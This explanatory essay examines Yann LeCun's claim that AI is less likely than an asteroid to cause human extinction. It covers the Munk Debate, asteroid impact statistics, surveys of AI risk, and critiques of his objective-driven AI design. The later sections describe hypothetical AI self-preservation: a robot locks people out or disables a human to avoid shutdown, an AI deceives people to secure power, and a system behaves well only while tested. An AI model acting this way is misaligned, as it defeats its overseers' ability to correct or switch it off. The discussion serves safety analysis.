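# Yann LeCun's claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction

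## What LeCun said, and how the asteroid comparison spread

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist. He, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their part in developing deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that today's AI systems rely on. Since 2023 LeCun has said that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is negligible, and he appears in published lists of experts' estimates as putting it below the risk from an asteroid. The asteroid comparison is a much stronger claim than saying the risk is small, and someone could easily reject the comparison while agreeing that the risk is small.

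LeCun began making these statements while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, which he has since left. By the time *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discussed his research, he was executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and a professor at New York University. AMI Labs had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University (2026). It works on systems that predict the results of actions and use those predictions to plan. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun considers LLMs a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and expects systems like those at AMI Labs to succeed where they fail.

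Extinction risk is the risk that all humans die. Existential risk is the broader risk of any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control to machines that leaves people alive. Superhuman AI means AI that does better than people at essentially all intellectual tasks. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give a p(doom) without a time limit, and they disagree about what counts. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The asteroid comparison fits only literal extinction well, because an asteroid could kill everyone but could not take control of society.

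### The Munk Debate

In mid-June 2023, at a Meta event in Paris, LeCun told the BBC that the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control was "preposterously ridiculous". According to Mogg's *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he said that machines would surpass human intelligence, but that this would take years if not decades, and that even then they would run in a data centre with an off switch.

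About a week later, on 22 June, he defended the same position before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, at one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. The resolution was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT, argued for it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. That definition covers the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as premature extinction, so LeCun was denying that AI posed either threat.

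LeCun and Mitchell reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too distant to take seriously, and the essay *Munk Debate on AI* quotes her calling the fears "unfounded speculations". She also doubted that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still lack the common sense to understand what they were asking for. LeCun expected superhuman AI and thought people would keep it safe. In an interview that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, he called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to the safety of jet engines. He argued that engineers would start with systems considerably less intelligent than humans and make them smarter gradually, rather than switch on a superintelligence all at once, and that they would not build such systems if they found they could not make them safe.

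Because of this difference, different evidence would count against each of them. Mitchell's argument would weaken if superhuman AI turned out to be near, but LeCun's would not, at least not directly, because his low estimate is largely a forecast that developers will see a danger coming and stop. His argument would weaken if they failed to see the danger, or saw it and carried on. LeCun also told The Hub that he was "not worried" because he had "a solution", though he said that today's LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe" and that his own safer design was still unbuilt and so untested.

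On stage, Bengio replied that if LeCun was proposing solutions to the safety problem, he must believe there was a problem to fix. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims there is nothing to worry about, but a weaker one to the claim that the remaining risk is low. Aircraft engineers also solve a real safety problem, and passengers are still right to board. Bengio's point does show that LeCun's estimate assumes the safety work gets done, so it doesn't measure how dangerous superhuman AI would be without that work.

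The audience vote has had more attention than it deserves. Before the debate, 67% supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system in the hall broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. An early report put the result at 61% to 39%. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) used that figure, and a reader later added the organisers' final tally of 64% to 36% beneath it. LeCun and Mitchell won, because the series' rules give the win to the side that gains votes. But the shift was only three or four points, von Wendt did not know how many people had voted by email, and those who did may not have been representative of the audience in the hall. The vote also didn't measure how large people thought the risk was. Tegmark said during the debate that his side was arguing only that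 the risk "is not zero percent", which someone could accept while agreeing with LeCun on everything else.

Von Wendt's account of the evening, which sets out the four speakers' views in a table, at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not the probability that such an AI would cause a disaster. It came from a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement-learning researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

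### Where the asteroid came from

The same table is the earliest trace of the asteroid comparison. Von Wendt posted it on 25 June 2023, three days after the debate. In LeCun's column, the entry for the probability of an existential catastrophe is "As small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid", which is von Wendt's wording. He introduced the table as a brief overview of the speakers' positions as he had understood them, and described himself as "heavily biased" towards the other side.

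He probably did not invent the comparison. The discussion beneath his account returns to it and adds that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, a detail that sounds remembered from a real exchange. The other written accounts are less specific. *Munk Debate on AI* reports LeCun as saying "the risk is negligible". Video Highlight also uses "negligible", and includes a remark that the risk is low "compared to other catastrophic events", but does not name the events or make clear who was speaking. None of the three gives a sentence about asteroids in LeCun's own words. A quotation would have to come from the recording of the debate, an hour-and-33-minute podcast by Munk Debates titled *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023). Until someone supplies one, LeCun's exact wording is unestablished.

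Asteroid comparisons were common in arguments about AI that year. In the spring of 2023, LeCun argued publicly on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI will kill everyone, and complained of "scaremongering about an asteroid". There the asteroid stood for the alleged danger itself, not for a measure of its probability. A week before the debate, Fortune (2023) set LeCun's dismissal beside Elon Musk's prediction that AI would hit people "like an asteroid". Because the image was so widely used, people could easily have attributed slightly different versions of it to the same speaker.

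Most people meet the comparison in the *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development. The list places LeCun near the bottom, just above the yearly risk of a shark attack, with the note "less likely than an asteroid" in brackets. The entry still describes him as working at Meta. PauseAI doesn't put the phrase in quotation marks or date it, and gives only a link for its origin. The phrase may come from a separate post or interview, or it may be the debate remark, changed in retelling.

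The small change in wording alters the claim. "As small as" puts the two risks at about the same level, while "less likely than" puts the AI risk below the asteroid risk by an unspecified amount. It is unclear whether LeCun himself ever moved from one phrase to the other, and writers who quote him as using either are going beyond the evidence.

The percentage attributed to LeCun is even less well sourced. An online encyclopedia's table of p(doom) values lists him at under 0.01%, dated 7 April 2024. The table cites a TechRadar article whose headline is about a different researcher's forecast, and its note on the figure reads "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". LeCun gives no percentage in any of his dated statements from 2023 to 2026 described here. Most likely, someone compiling the table converted his comparison into a number to fill the column. The conversion is also loose, because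 0.01% is 10,000 times the asteroid risk that Tegmark named. Someone could put the risk from AI well below 0.01% and still think AI far more dangerous than asteroids.

The same thing has happened to at least one of his other remarks. In October 2024, when asked whether AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity, LeCun answered "complete B.S.", and PC Gamer put the reply in its headline. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*, a machine-made page, cites that reply as evidence that he estimates the extinction risk as "Effectively zero". LeCun might accept that summary, but his reply expressed contempt and didn't give an estimate. At the Munk Debate, where he had time to choose a word, he chose "negligible".

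### From 2023 to the present

LeCun's view has hardly changed since. In an interview with the Financial Times he again called the fear of AI wiping out humanity "preposterous" and said that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, according to an Insider report reproduced in Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*. By May 2026 he was also criticizing the effect of the warnings. He told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that fears of extinction were "extremely destructive" as well as wrong, and that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would end the human race. He advised people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in talking up the power of what they sell. LeCun has an interest too, since his own company is built on the premise that theirs have taken the wrong approach.

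LeCun's most categorical statement so far came on 1 October 2026, in an interview for Fortune titled *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Forlini (2026) wrote that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline needs the same caution as the lists, because in the body of the article "zero concerns" is his response to a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, not to extinction. The headline barely misrepresents him, since he says "at all" about extinction a few words earlier, but the two questions are different because a person can be relaxed about a badly contained software agent in 2026 and still wonder about a superhuman one later.

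LeCun's reasons have changed slightly more than his conclusion. On 12 October 2026, at a press event in Seoul, he dismissed AI domination as science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The Korean reporter Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, also reports that he repeated his 2023 argument that progress comes gradually, so no all-powerful AI can suddenly appear. His point about current AI is closer to what Mitchell argued in Toronto, but it applies only while AI remains weak, and LeCun himself expects machines to become smarter than people.

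He was also milder about LLMs. In 2023 he had called them intrinsically unsafe, but in Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune them (adjust them with further training) so that they do not give dangerous answers. The two remarks do not necessarily conflict, because part of his concern in 2023 was what would happen if such systems ever reached human-level intelligence, while in Seoul he was talking about the answers that chatbots give now.

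The comparison itself has changed most. In September 2026 Axios quoted LeCun as saying that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios didn't say when or where he made the remark, so he may have made it earlier. It is a much weaker claim than the one about asteroids. Nuclear weapons exist in large numbers and governments have plans for using them, whereas asteroid impacts big enough to cause human extinction are extremely rare. AI could be a lot less likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity and still be many times more likely to do so than an asteroid. The newer remark doesn't retract the asteroid claim, but it doesn't support it either.

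The first half of the remark may matter more. If every guess is wild, that includes the guess that AI is as likely as an asteroid to cause human extinction. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, made a similar point to CNN, calling such estimates a "gut feeling".

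## How the two probabilities compare

Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids to within a factor of about ten. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, so the AI half of LeCun's comparison depends on judgement.

### The risk from asteroids

Geologists have recognised about 200 impact structures on Earth. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, warn that this record is incomplete and badly biased, because erosion and the recycling of the Earth's crust have erased most craters older than about 650 million years. The most relevant crater is Chicxulub in Mexico, which is about 180 km across. The object that made it 66 million years ago was roughly 10 km wide and wiped out the dinosaurs, so discussions of human extinction usually start from impacts of that size.

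A second estimate comes from telescope observations. Astronomers count the asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth, correct for the ones they have probably missed, and multiply by the chance that any one of them hits. For example, there are 17 known near-Earth asteroids more than 5 km wide, and each has a chance of roughly 0.0013 to 0.0015 of hitting the Earth in a million years, which gives 22 to 26 impacts per billion years. Nesvorný and his co-authors checked this by simulating more than 42,000 large asteroids, in three versions each, for a billion years. They got 16 to 32 impacts, which is good agreement for such different methods.

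Estimated impact rates for asteroids over 10 km are lower and vary more. *Solar System Objects Observed in the SDSS Commissioning Data* (2001) used the round figure of one impact per 100 million years. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) reported that earlier studies implied about seven impacts per billion years and argued that the true rate was below one per billion years.

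| Estimate | Impacts over 10 km per billion years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| *Solar System Objects Observed in the SDSS Commissioning Data* | about 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Earlier studies, as summarised in 2017 | about 7 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Nesvorný and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million |
| *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* | 0.8 | 1 in 12 million |

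These figures leave out comets, which would add little. *The Chicxulub Impactor* (2021) estimates that a comet big enough to make a crater like Chicxulub hits Earth about once every 3.8 billion years.

The first row is based on one impact per 100 million years, which is a chance of 1 in 100 million per year, or 1 in a million per century. The chance of extinction must be lower, because such an impact would not necessarily kill everyone. Many mammals and birds survived Chicxulub, and people can store food and build shelters. If one in ten such impacts killed everyone, to take an illustrative figure, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 10 million per century.

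Smaller asteroids hit far more often. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates the average gap between impacts of asteroids over 1 km at 570,000 to 660,000 years. Such impacts would have global effects, according to ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered*, but at that rate our ancestors have already lived through several.

All of these are long-run averages, and the risk for this century is probably lower because astronomers have found most of the large asteroids. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 over 1 km and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. The philosopher Toby Ord took this into account in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance that an asteroid over 10 km hits in the next century at less than 1 in 150 million, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from any asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million. One in a million per century is therefore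 a high estimate for asteroids alone, and using it as the benchmark favours LeCun, since the AI risk could be higher and still fall below it.

Tegmark's figure of 1 in 100 million is consistent with this, but the comment that reports it, beneath *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gives no time period. He probably meant per year, which would match the familiar round figure of one impact per 100 million years. He could also have meant over the coming century, because 1 in 100 million is close to Ord's figure for large asteroids after accounting for the surveys. The difference matters because estimates of AI risk usually cover a century or more, so comparing one with a yearly asteroid risk makes AI look a hundred times worse relative to asteroids than it should.

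The 0.01% attributed to LeCun, or 1 in 10,000, is a hundred times the benchmark asteroid risk for a century, although TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* equates the two. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord gave about 1 in 10,000 per century as his best guess for all natural extinction risks combined, including supervolcanoes, which he considers the biggest known one.

### Surveys and forecasts of AI risk

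In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10, which is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids and comets. He could estimate natural risks partly because humanity has survived them for some 2,000 centuries, so they cannot be very high. There is no such record for a technology nobody has built yet, so his AI figure rests on his judgement.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the most widely quoted survey, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in late 2023. The survey received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. Some of them estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%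 because a minority gave very high figures. Since the question included disempowerment, the results do not show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was.

Other respondents answered versions with no time limit. The median estimate was 5% for advances in AI causing such an outcome, but 10% for humans' inability to control AI causing it. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that mentioning a specific danger raised the estimates.

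The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants made forecasts on their own, then argued in teams and revised them. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so its figures suit the asteroid comparison better than the survey's do. Even the superforecasters' estimate is 3,800 times the asteroid benchmark.

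The institute also found that the public's estimates depended heavily on how it asked the question. When it asked for a percentage, the median estimate of extinction from AI was a few percent. When it showed people examples of rare events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 30 million, which is below the asteroid benchmark and would support LeCun's claim. But changing the format moved the estimate by a factor of around a million, so neither answer is much evidence of the actual risk from AI.

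In 2025 the institute checked how the tournament's short-term forecasts had turned out. Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given it about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. It reached that standard in July 2025. The experts, who were more worried about extinction, had come closer, but overall, people who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

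Another 2025 study, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable AIs with very different goals would seek the same things, such as resources and staying switched on. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who find the subject implausible may not read about it.

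The estimates that caused the most public alarm in 2026 came from individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September, after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. In October Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Hinton has given two numbers, more than 50% on his own view and 10 to 20% after allowing for other people's views. These estimates cover different periods and assume different things, so averaging them would make no sense.

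These results don't establish that the risk is 5% or 0.38%. Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world. The people who answered the 2023 survey may also have been more interested in the risk than the 85% who did not. But the results do show how unusual it is to put the risk as low as that of an asteroid. The superforecasters were the sceptics of the tournament, and LeCun's claim implies that even they overestimated the risk by a factor of thousands.

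### How confident LeCun would need to be

A simple calculation can show how sure someone must be to put the risk below 1 in a million, though it can't settle how big the risk is. Assume, purely for illustration, that superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and that if people lose control of it there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. If c is the chance of losing control, given that such AI arrives, the risk of extinction by this route is 0.5 × c × 0.1, or 0.05c. For that to be below 1 in a million, c must be below 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

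That would have to cover every developer and every superhuman system for the rest of the century. It also leaves out the possibility that people would deliberately use AI to kill everyone. Someone who thought superhuman AI had only a 1% chance of arriving could allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control. Mitchell might argue for something like that, but LeCun expects superhuman AI, so his low total has to depend almost entirely on his confidence that people will stay in control.

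A second calculation allows for the chance that that confidence is misplaced. It uses a method from *Probing the Improbable* (2010), in which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as those for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They pointed out that such an argument may contain a mistake. The total risk is therefore the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

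Suppose someone is 99% sure of an argument that superhuman AI will be safe, and thinks the chance of extinction is 1% if the argument is wrong. Both figures are again illustrative. The second part of the sum is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so the total is at least a hundred times the asteroid benchmark, even if there is no risk when the argument is sound. To get the total down to 1 in a million, the person would have to be 99.99% sure of the argument.

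Experts' safety calculations have failed before. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Enrico Fermi offered bets before the first atomic test in 1945 on whether it would ignite the atmosphere, though Hans Bethe had calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. Bethe was right. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, so the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Both groups included excellent physicists working with well-tested theory, but no one has a well-tested theory of superhuman AI.

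### Whether such numbers mean anything

A sceptic can reply that calculations like these make any imagined disaster look serious. Superhuman AI has no base rate, meaning there are no past cases that show how often it goes wrong, so the author can choose any inputs. This is a good objection, especially to the second calculation. Applying its two 1% estimates to 10,000 different imagined catastrophes would imply about one extinction per century. The 1% chance of extinction if the safety argument fails needs separate support, which the method does not provide.

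Unlike most imagined disasters, this one involves something that large companies are trying to build, and LeCun himself thinks they or their successors will succeed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in *Munk AI debate*, an essay he posted five days after the event. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer to Earth each year. Nobody would have a tested model of what the aliens would do, but it would plainly be wrong to call the danger negligible. The example shows that having no base rate is a poor reason for putting a risk near zero. It doesn't show that AI is as dangerous as an alien fleet, and a sceptic could fairly object that people design AI but not aliens.

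In the comments on the essay, one reader worried that demanding near-certainty of safety comes close to "Pascal's Mugging", an argument in which a large enough imagined harm outweighs any improbability. The reply was that with 8 billion people alive, even a 1 in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. That is a reason to spend something on prevention, as governments already do for asteroids, but it isn't evidence that the probability is higher.

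Axios quotes both LeCun and Hinton saying that every estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess. If they are right, the sensible conclusion is to hold no precise figure, which is quite different from holding a figure close to zero. Someone unsure enough to give a 1 in 100 chance to the view that the risk is 10% must put the overall risk at 1 in 1,000 or higher, however small they think the risk is otherwise. The same uncertainty counts against AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%.

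LeCun could argue instead that the risk is low because no invention has ever killed everyone. That argument is reasonable, and someone could use it to defend an estimate well below Hinton's. But it can't support an estimate of 1 in a million, because people have made far fewer than a million inventions that could do global harm, and none so far has been more intelligent than humans.

LeCun's low estimate also assumes that people will do the safety work Bengio pressed him about in Toronto. Byrnes compares the risk from AI to the risk of fire spreading through a city. Fires rarely do this now because fire departments and building codes prevent it. An outsider may therefore see it as a minor problem, but a fire chief has to treat it as extremely serious. LeCun and his opponents on stage could have agreed about how likely a catastrophe was and still have disagreed about whether to call it a threat,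 because he was assuming the prevention work would be done and they were asking people to do it.

The asteroid figure of 1 in a million per century comes from how often asteroids hit the Earth when nobody intervenes, and finding an asteroid with a telescope does not change its orbit. LeCun is therefore comparing the risk from AI after engineers have made it safe with the risk from asteroids if no one tries to deflect them.

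## The design argument for safe AI

LeCun is confident that engineers will do the safety work because they have done such work before. His main example is the turbojet. He told The Hub before the debate that nobody had yet invented an AI with human-level intelligence, so asking how to make one safe was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930".

### The jet-engine analogy

The date 1930 suits the comparison because the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent that January but had no working engine to test until 1937. LeCun is right that nobody can prove the safety of a machine that does not exist.

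Nobody can show that the risk from such a machine is tiny, either. An engineer looking at Whittle's drawings in 1930 could not have known whether jets would crash once in a thousand flights or once in ten million. The jet analogy is a good reason to wait and see, but it doesn't support the confident forecast that the asteroid comparison requires.

Jet engines also became safe partly through accidents. In 1989, half a century after the first jet flight, a cracked fan disc burst in the tail engine of an airliner over Iowa and destroyed the hydraulics the pilots needed to steer. More than 100 people died, and American regulators tightened inspections of such discs. Tegmark replied in the debate that trial and error fails when a single accident could be final.

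LeCun expects early accidents to stay small because development will be gradual and weak systems will be confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. This approach would catch any fault that weak and strong systems share. But unlike a jet engine, a sufficiently capable AI system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, so the approach might miss a fault that appears only in such systems.

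Bengio remarked on stage that offering a solution concedes that there is a problem. An argument LeCun made to The Hub answers this better than the analogy does. He said that people will not want dangerous machines, so developers have no incentive to build them. On this view the problem is real but carries little risk, because developers must solve it to have anything worth selling. As precedents he gave nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, both of which people abandoned as too dangerous.

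These precedents support LeCun's argument less than he suggests. Orion would have flown by exploding nuclear bombs behind itself. The restraint came partly from governments, because a 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end the project. The danger was also obvious before any launch, whereas a superhuman AI could be useful and appear safe for years before it did serious harm.

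### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun's solution is objective-driven AI, a design in which a system chooses actions by predicting their results and minimising built-in costs. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described it in a position paper, before anyone had built the whole system. To plan, the system would go through six steps:

1. A perception module turns sensor data x into a summary of the current state of the world, s[0] = Enc(x).
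2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that each action leads to, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number C(s[t]), which is higher for worse states. The plan's total cost is F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where T is the last step of the plan.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower F, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a plan with a low total.
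6. The system carries out the first action, observes what happens and plans again.

Control engineers have used this kind of loop, called model-predictive control, for decades. The main difference is that LeCun's system would learn its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

The cost has two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write and the system cannot change. TC is the critic, which learns to estimate the intrinsic cost that will follow from a state, so the system can account for consequences beyond the end of its plan. To train the critic, the system retrieves an old state from memory, compares the critic's estimate with the intrinsic cost recorded later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference.

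The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s). Each term stands for one drive, such as avoiding damage or keeping the battery charged. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task.

Guardrails are additional cost terms. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) separated them from the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail terms are fixed and apply to every predicted state along the way, so a plan that reaches the goal by doing harm cannot score well. He said they could make such systems "safe by construction".

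He contrasted this with LLMs. If each piece of text an LLM produces has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n pieces stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and n at 1,000, that is about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A world model's errors can also build up over a long plan, because it feeds each prediction into the next. Replanning after every action limits the damage only if the first action was not harmful.

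The choice of plan depends on the costs and predictions. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee across a room where a child is playing, and someone may switch the robot off before it finishes. It has three possible plans. All the costs are invented, and the cost for the collision guardrail is 1,000 times the predicted probability of hitting the child.

| Plan | Time | Risk of being switched off | Collision guardrail | Interference guardrail | Total |
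|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the edge of the room | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Cut across, past the child | 2 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 26 |
| Lock people out, then go round | 9 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 59 |

The robot goes round the edge, as its designers would want. But if the world model mistakenly puts the chance of hitting the child at 0.1% instead of 2%, the collision cost falls from 20 to 1, the shortcut's total falls to 7, and the robot cuts across. The guardrail still has the right weight, but the collision cost is calculated from a false prediction. A strict rule against any plan with more than a 1% chance of collision would fail in the same way.

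If the world model is right but the designers forgot the interference guardrail, the robot locks people out, because the total cost of doing so is only 9. It does the same if the guardrail's weight is cut to a twentieth, which makes the total 11.5. In the 2022 paper, the terms of the intrinsic cost are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights. A term with a weight near zero has almost no effect, so a safe version would have to fix the guardrails' weights as well.

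The paper also describes a faster mode, which LeCun compares to human habit. The system trains a policy to imitate its planned actions, then acts on what it perceives without running the world model or computing the cost. A guardrail would affect these actions only through what the policy had learned from earlier plans, and the policy might imitate those plans badly in an unfamiliar situation.

### Byrnes's objection

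Safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed criticism of the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the architecture could lead to powerful AI and that a safe version may be possible. But he objects that LeCun never says what code to put in the intrinsic cost, and that the few drives LeCun suggests would probably produce an AI that tried to escape human control.

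Some of those drives concern the AI's own condition, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. If a robot has a drive to keep its battery charged, and it predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply, perhaps by deceiving them. Byrnes considers leaving these drives out, but argues that an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and that even a useful goal like designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to gain resources and stay switched on. Treating the AI well would not be enough either, because an agent without any built-in concern for people might cooperate only while that served its goals.

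LeCun also suggests drives that would make the AI kind, such as a lower cost when it sees happy people or when people praise it. The paper doesn't explain how to build these drives, so Byrnes works out one way. People label video from the robot's cameras, scoring how happy the humans in each frame are, whether they are praising the robot and whether they are in pain. Engineers train a neural network to reproduce the scores, freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines the AI strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin. They are delirious and keep thanking it, so the network gives the scene excellent scores.

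He does not predict that exact outcome. The network learned from ordinary scenes, and nobody knows how it would score scenes unlike any it was trained on. The critic could make similar mistakes about unfamiliar plans. Planning makes both problems worse, because the actor searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost and can find a terrible plan that the system wrongly scores as excellent.

 

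The coffee example has only three plans, so an error matters only if it affects one of them. A superhuman planner might compare billions of plans, and then even very rare errors would turn up. According to VentureBeat, LeCun told Newsweek that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". That is reassuring only if the goals are right. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that minimising such a cost is mathematically equivalent to maximising a reward in reinforcement learning, so the design has the old problem of choosing a reward that captures what people want.

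One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one source of error, but said that people would then have to label internal states they could not easily interpret. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of those states could shift while the fixed cost that takes them as input stayed the same. Another suggestion was to update the world model very slowly, perhaps leaving it largely unchanged for five years at a time, and to train separate networks to translate its states into text. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes further changes to the architecture. Nobody has shown that these research ideas would work in a superhuman system.

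LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. He comes closest in his Harvard slides, where he says that developers will solve alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, and that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities" because they make laws. Laws show that imperfect rules can work well enough, but they work partly because the police are stronger than most lawbreakers and because legislators can close a loophole after someone has used it. Neither condition would necessarily hold for a superhuman AI.

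A defender of LeCun could add that a position paper leaves every part of a design vague, not just safety. Byrnes responds that the order of the work matters, because if researchers solve everything except the intrinsic cost, they will have published a recipe for powerful AI without knowing how to control it.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun also argues that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire to dominate, a point that does not depend on the details of his design. He told The Hub that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they mostly live alone and, he said, have no desire to dominate anybody. He also argues that the most intelligent people usually aren't the ones who want to be leaders. In his view, a machine would have whatever drives its designers gave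 it, and they would have no reason to include a wish for power.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition. But the usual argument for AI risk, instrumental convergence, does not assume that AI wants power. Bengio made this argument to The Hub, saying that an agent has to survive to achieve anything and may need to control its surroundings to survive, which could include pleasing or fooling people. In the coffee example, the robot locks people out because being switched off would stop it from delivering the coffee, not because it dislikes them or wants to rule them.

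The orangutans' history also counts against LeCun's argument. They are critically endangered, largely because people have cleared their forests for timber and farmland, with no particular wish to dominate orangutans.

LeCun had already debated the point in October 2019, in a public exchange on Facebook with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and could disable a human who might otherwise switch it off. The robot's best plan includes disabling the human, even though it has no survival instinct. When Bengio asked LeCun to respond, LeCun said that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, and that designers would keep the ability to add new terms to the objective if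 the robot behaved badly.

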